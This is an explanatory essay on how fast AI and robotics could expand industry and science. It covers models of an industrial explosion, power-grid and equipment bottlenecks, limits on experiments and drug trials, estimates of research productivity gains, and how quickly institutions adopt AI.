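China grew somewhat faster, partly because it was also catching up in technology. If the same country reinvested everything, its capital would grow 25% a year. To reach Binder's figure of 56% with paid robots, it would also have to stop building things that don't help make more factories, such as houses and shops. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery rises from 1% to 17% of output, and construction from 5% to nearly 20%.

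Binder argues that countries reinvest so little today because new factories would have no workers to staff them. That explanation fits the United States better than China, which had the workers and still consumed more than half of what it produced. Binder expects competition between countries and companies to push reinvestment higher. If two countries started equal and one reinvested all its output while the other reinvested half, the first would produce twice as much as the second after about two years. This might persuade governments to reinvest more, but people who own robots may also want to spend some of their income on things like bigger houses.

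### The first doubling is the slowest

Today's economy makes too few machine tools to start growing at the maximum rate. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition industry by industry, assuming that robots and AI can already do all human work and that nobody's consumption falls. In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because current output is small compared with what the new economy needs. Power generation grows most slowly, because it is already a large industry and new plants need a lot of capital.

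With realistic construction times and saving rates, energy output takes about four to five years to double. The second doubling takes a little over two more years if the economy saves half its output. Early investment has a limited effect on how soon output doubles. In a simpler version of the model, putting 13% of GDP into automated factories doubles total output in about five years, and putting in just 0.1% still doubles it in about twelve.

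Before robots are ready, AI could direct human workers, which is how Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to begin. Someone who has never installed a machine tool could follow instructions through a headset while an AI watched for mistakes. Factories could then open without waiting for enough skilled installers. But the number of people would still limit the number of machines installed, so this can shorten the economy's first doubling but can't keep it doubling.

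One objection from readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* is that advanced chips might hold everything back, because their production is very complex and takes years to expand. Binder doubts this, since chips are a small share of the capital required. But chips could be a bottleneck even if their share of spending is small, and the tables can't settle the question. Binder admits that the data could hide such a bottleneck inside a larger industry.

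The other objection is that somebody has to want all this output. Binder answers that bringing everyone up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That would justify three or four doublings. Further growth would need new kinds of goods or other buyers, such as armies.

### Robots that can do the work

Binder's calculations assume robots that can do any physical job, which nobody has built. Current robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, and a production line is more predictable than the inside of an old house. If the success rate applied to each part, a robot handling 100 parts an hour would leave four failures for someone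 to fix.

Robots could be cheap once they work well enough. A humanoid uses much the same kinds of parts as a car. Binder reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized one for around $13,500, while Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-size one. Suppose a robot costs $30,000 and replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour, day and night:

$30,000 / ($30 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 0.11 years, or six weeks

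Full-size humanoid robots currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but their speed and reliability matter as much as their price. A $200,000 robot working at human speed would pay for itself in nine months. At a quarter of that speed, it would take three years.

In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million about four years after full automation. Epoch AI reviewed component suppliers and found that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030, but only if demand suddenly surged. Both are estimates of what factories could produce, not of when robots will be good enough to buy in such numbers.

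### Power plants and grids in 2026

Data centers show how quickly physical capital can grow when investors have plenty of money. They used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's April 2026 report, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. In its November outlook, the agency projected that they would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That would be growth of about 16% a year from 2025.

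Spending is growing much faster. The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centers, and the IEA expected this to rise by another 75% in 2026. Yet its April forecast for electricity use in 2030 was close to the one from a year earlier. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) attributes this to bottlenecks in equipment, grid connections, memory and chip packaging.

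*The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the International Energy Agency's findings, gives waiting times of two to three years for transformers, about five years for gas turbines, and one to two years for high-end memory. Manufacturers are expanding their existing factories but building few new ones, so in the short run additional orders mostly lengthen the wait.

Some developers try to avoid the grid by building their own gas plants. They have proposed 70 gigawatts of power plants at data centers, but only 5.6 gigawatts are under construction. To keep the supply reliable, each site also needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, and developers have to wait for the same turbines as everyone else.

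Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the November outlook lists 93 large AI sites with a combined planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts. That is roughly Britain's peak demand, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news report. If these sites ran at full power all year, they would use about 438 terawatt-hours, nearly as much as all data centers did in 2025. In some of the main markets, planned data centers would together need more power than the whole grid's current peak demand.

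Even so, 50 gigawatts could run digital workers equivalent to more than 500 million full-time employees if, as Binder assumes, a 12-kilowatt server can match about 30 human brains at once. Running day and night, each server could supply the hours of about 130 full-time employees, at around 90 watts per employee. The total is very uncertain because estimates of the brain's computing power span four orders of magnitude.

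The number of digital workers can also grow faster than the power supply if each one needs less electricity. The IEA expects AI data centers to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, which is about 25% growth a year. At that rate, the energy per worker would have to halve each year for the number of workers to grow 2.5-fold a year. That seems possible, since the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. However, agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text generation, so harder work uses up some of this saving.

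Power is a more serious limit on factories. In Binder's transition, the economy's entire energy output doubles in four to five years. The IEA expects data centers to take about five years to double their electricity use, and to account for only about 3% of the world's electricity demand in 2030. This suggests that the first doubling could easily take longer than Binder's model implies. It doesn't refute the model, which begins with robots that can build turbines and transformers, whereas today's manufacturers depend on human workers and worry that demand may fall again.

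Equipment shortages explain only part of the delay. Worldwide, projects totaling more than 2,500 gigawatts, including solar farms, batteries and data centers, are waiting for grid connections, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. Better use of existing lines and more flexible connection rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts to connect in the near term.

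### What extra workers can and cannot speed up

Digital workers can design a factory much faster than people, and robots could build and maintain it around the clock. Most factories now take one to two years to build, although Tesla's plant in Shanghai took 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews could build one in three to six months. In the model, cutting the average time before a new building becomes useful from two years to six months shortens the economy's doubling time from about 17 months to 13.

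Concrete usually needs about four weeks to reach the strength engineers design for, and extra workers can't make it cure faster. But a thousand foundations can cure at the same time, so curing delays each building without limiting how many an economy can start.

Poor ore takes more digging and processing, which extra workers can do if they have more machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much capital over the first several doublings. This would barely slow growth, because mining is only about 1% of output. Rarer metals could be a bigger problem. One reader calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the economy produces.

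Oil would run short much sooner, because building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. If the economy switched to nuclear power or to solar panels with four hours of battery storage, its doubling time would rise from about 11 months to between 17 and 18 months. Binder agrees with a reader that four hours of storage is not enough, so the solar figure is too optimistic.

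Land and heat become serious limits later. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. If energy use grew in proportion to output, seven doublings would raise it to about 2,560 terawatts. Fuel or nuclear plants supplying that much would release about 5 watts of heat per square meter of the Earth's surface, more than the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels would add less heat, because the ground already absorbs most of the sunlight they would capture. But if they generated an average of 40 watts per square meter, they would cover more than 40% of the world's land.

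## Experiments, trials and institutions that set their own pace

Some work takes a certain amount of time however many workers and machines there are, because it depends on living things or needs people's agreement first. Even if robots built a thousand new laboratories, the human cells in them would still divide only about once a day.

### Why some experiments can't be hurried

Suppose a biologist edits a gene in one human cell and needs a million copies of that cell for a test. The cells have to double 20 times, which takes about 20 days. A thousand more biologists could grow a thousand other cell lines in the same 20 days, but none would finish sooner. Animals take longer. Mice need two to three months to produce a new generation, and breeding two altered genes into the same line usually takes at least two generations.

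Trials in people also depend on how quickly an illness develops. To show that a drug prevents heart attacks, researchers have to wait until enough people have had one:

waiting time in years = heart attacks needed / (participants × yearly risk)

If researchers need to observe 150 heart attacks and each participant has a 1% risk per year, a trial with 5,000 people takes three years, and one with 30,000 takes six months. Recruiting more people helps only up to a point, because a six-month trial can't show the benefit of a drug that takes two years to work.

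### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Dario Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, asks how much such limits would slow down millions of AI copies that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners and work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, who are of little use without planes. He lists five things that could run short or get in the way:

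- The outside world moves at its own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and the behavior of governments.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

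Amodei expects intelligence to make many of these limits avoidable over time. For example, researchers might develop cell tests that replace some animal studies. He forecasts that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, or about ten times the normal pace.

The forecast relies on a small number of major discoveries, such as new microscopes and CRISPR. Amodei estimates that about one occurs each year and that together they drive more than half of biology's progress. He thinks more talent could make them ten times as frequent, because the same few people often make several of them and many could have been made years earlier. If these discoveries account for exactly half of progress and nothing else speeds up, biology would advance 5.5 times as fast. Amodei reaches a tenfold speedup by assuming that most of the remaining progress follows from these discoveries.

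CRISPR is weaker evidence than it seems. Amodei points out that biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to use it for editing genes. They didn't just overlook this use, though. The biologists who first noticed the repeated DNA in 1987 didn't know what it did, and experiments didn't confirm that it protects bacteria from viruses until 2007.

An example shows why Amodei is open to a tenfold speedup but doubts a hundredfold one. Suppose a cure needs ten discoveries in a row, each of which now takes ten years. A tenfold speedup would deliver the cure in 10 years instead of 100. For a hundredfold speedup, researchers would have to make each discovery in about five weeks, less time than it takes to breed one generation of mice.

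TsviBT (2026), in *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, suggests that if AI stays broadly similar to today's, some tasks might go 10 or 100 times faster, but designing new kinds of experiments and understanding concepts would speed up only a little. The major discoveries Amodei predicts require those abilities, so his forecast depends on AI that is much better at them.

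### One drug from idea to approval

Developing a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years, according to the trade publication R&D World. The table below uses round numbers to divide a hypothetical drug's 12-year development into stages. Patients have to take the drug for six months before doctors can tell whether it works.

| Stage | Years of thinking and paperwork | Years of lab work, recruiting and treatment | The same, with no delays in setup or recruiting |
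|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing the drug | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Animal tests | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| First safety trial in people | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Medium-sized trial | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Large trial | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Approval | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 7 | 2.25 |

If thinking and paperwork took no time, the project would still last seven years, only 1.7 times faster than today. If there were also no delays in setting up experiments and finding patients, it would take two and a quarter years, 5.3 times faster than today. But a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease might need a large trial with five years of treatment, and the shortest possible project would then take almost seven years.

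Design can take up very little of the time needed to develop a vaccine. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in about two days in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorize it until that December, so faster design could have saved less than 1% of the time. Amodei argues that regulators should have approved such vaccines in about two months. But Moderna's large trial took almost four months to produce its first result, so regulators would have had to decide without it.

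The AI-designed drug rentosertib followed a similar pattern. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for this lung disease treatment, and had a candidate by early 2021, after about 18 months. The results of a trial with 71 patients appeared in June 2025, more than four years later, although treatment lasted only 12 weeks for each patient.

AI has since become much better at early design work. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, from August 2026, reports that Claude models designed proteins that attached to 14 of 15 targets. This step used to take a specialist weeks or months per target. But saving three months would shorten a 12-year project by only 2%, and a protein that attaches to its target can still be harmful or useless in patients. Anthropic is also starting to search for drugs against neglected diseases, but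 R&D World reports that the company has not said what it will do with promising candidates.

Choosing better drugs to test could matter more than choosing them faster. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, without any trial getting shorter. Companies could also run more projects at once, as Amodei expects, if they could find enough laboratories and patients.

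### Why estimates of research gains run from 1.4 to 16

In *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), 98% of the academic ChatGPT users who answered OpenAI's survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their own field. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google and MIT, reports that AI saves scientists nearly seven hours a week and that they spend most of that time on more research. But some stages of research handle the extra work less well than others. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), nearly half of the 637 researchers surveyed had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

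In November 2026, EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reported estimates that ranged from doubled research output to a 15-fold increase. They come from Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), a study led by Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones and Lukas Althoff. (Benjamin Jones is not the Charles Jones whose growth models appear throughout the debate.)

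| Field | Today's AI, used by everyone | AI does 75% of nonphysical work | AI does all nonphysical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times the output | 7 | 15–16 |
| Computer science | 1.96 | About 8 | 15–16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 2–3 | 3–4 |

These are scenarios, and nobody has observed such gains. The researchers say the scenarios are not forecasts, according to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) names three factors that determine such results: the share of tasks AI does, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. Together, these factors explain most of the spread in results.

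To estimate the share of tasks, Anthropic's team used a list of 7,262 research tasks in 34 fields and had a language model judge which ones suit AI best. They concluded that today's AI could take over 27 to 52% of researchers' hours, depending on the field. 凤凰网's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the costs they assumed. An hour of a researcher's time costs $95, and AI can replace it with 12 minutes of work at $30 an hour, or $6. If AI takes over a share a of the hours, a fixed budget then buys roughly this much more research:

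gain = 1 / (1 − a × (1 − 6/95))

This simple version gives a gain of 1.34 when a is 27% and 1.95 when a is 52%, close to the published figures, which run from 1.35 for the arts to 2.02 for statistics. When a is 75%, it gives only 3.4, well below the 7 or 8 in the table, so in the middle scenario AI presumably does more than 75% of the tasks it is best at.

If AI does everything, the gain is 95/6, or about 15.8. The ceiling of 16 is therefore just the ratio of two assumed prices, and it would be 32 if AI cost half as much.

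In laboratory fields such as chemistry, about 40% of researchers' time goes to hands-on work, which AI doesn't do in any of the scenarios. With σ at 0.5, the weak-link argument gives:

gain = 1 / (0.4 + 0.6 × √(6/95))² ≈ 3.3

This agrees with the published range of three to four. Cheaper AI would help these fields much less, since even free AI would raise the gain only to 6.25. If robots did half of the hands-on work as cheaply as AI does the rest, the gain for a chemist would be about 6.2, almost as much as with free AI. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, by Hall, reports that AI currently helps researchers less in the lab than elsewhere.

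All these figures measure research per dollar. They include the hour a biologist spends preparing cells but not the weeks the cells then spend growing, so a threefold gain might mean three times as many experiments that each take as long as before. Radar Digital notes that the model also leaves out some equipment and material costs and the quality of the hypotheses. Fifteen times as many studies would be worth less than fifteen times as much if most of them addressed unimportant questions. The 528 scientists in Anthropic's survey considered generating ideas the most important activity for new discoveries, but it made up only 4.2% of research sessions in Claude and 2.1% in Claude Code.

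### Adoption at the speed of organizations

A discovery has no economic effect until people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that adopting AI will take decades, as it did with electricity. They distinguish between improving AI models, building products with them, and getting organizations to change how they work. Models can improve very quickly without organizations changing much faster.

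Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners at first gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the factory around the flow of work and retrained workers, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes can kill people, because hospitals and regulators will want evidence from real use, and somebody has to be legally responsible.

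Medical companies seem to fit this description so far. Anthropic's *The Claude Science product guide* (2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which 78% of drug and medical technology leaders expected AI to play a central role in major change this year, but only 14% had fully built it into daily work. Academic funding is also slow. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that a grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, if the application succeeds. A biologist whose agents finish an analysis overnight may still wait more than a year for funding to test the result.

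In a later essay, *Could AI slow science?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI may even slow scientific progress. The number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed constant or slowed. They think AI is likely to widen this gap, though not necessarily in every field. The gap doesn't prove that institutions are wasting the effort, because the idea production function predicts the same pattern when ideas get harder to find.

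In a November 2025 joint statement with the AI 2027 team, which expects faster change, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that much more capable AI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. Their argument is therefore strongest for AI that still needs people to reorganize work around it. Digital workers able to run whole companies could start new ones without waiting for old ones to change, though they would still need customers, permits and contracts.

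### A conference with twice as many papers

When AI speeds up one part of a system, the people who do the rest can face more work, as in theoretical computer science. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027. In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 edition showed 1,665. If each paper needs three reviews, the total has grown from about 2,400 reviews to about 5,000.

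The STOC 2027 program committee now limits each author to five submissions because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them (*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, 2026). Every submission is public and carries its authors' names, and one author has to explain the work in a video. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

The limit ties the supply of papers to the number of people. A thousand authors who each write alone can submit at most 5,000 papers, no matter how many digital researchers they run. If a model produces hundreds of manuscripts at once, as OpenAI's did in October, presenting them all at STOC would require many human authors.

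Proof-checking software can do much of the work of finding errors, but it can't determine which results deserve attention. The committee also wants to know whether a person understands the paper, and reviewing software can't ensure that someone does. Still, the organizers changed their rules within one yearly cycle, so institutions can evidently move quickly under enough pressure, even if they first respond by slowing things down.

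### Whether institutions would speed up

People who expect faster growth reply that those who delay will lose out to competitors. A company that waits ten years to reorganize may lose its customers to one built around AI from the start. Countries compete as well. In 2018 China began to let drug trials go ahead unless regulators objected within 60 working days, and it has since become one of the largest hosts of new trials. But Amodei himself names nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that regulation or misplaced fear held back. Countries had strong reasons to compete in both, but that didn't prevent decades of delay.

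Emergencies provide another precedent. Governments sped up COVID vaccines by paying for factories before the trials had finished and letting companies overlap stages that normally follow one another. But they did this for a handful of vaccines against one disease, with tens of thousands of volunteers and an outbreak that produced infections quickly. A thousand ordinary drugs would have to compete for patients and money. Amodei's better argument is that drugs with large benefits need smaller trials, because researchers can see a big effect in fewer people. If AI designs much better drugs, trials could get faster without a change in the rules.

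Digital workers can also do the paperwork. According to R&D World, documents and data processing take up years of a typical drug's development. In the 12-year example, thinking and paperwork together take five years. Regulators could use agents to read applications, just as companies use agents to write them. This shortens the wait only if the speed of review grows more than the number of applications. If an agency reviews applications three times as fast but receives three times as many, a new drug waits as long as it does now.
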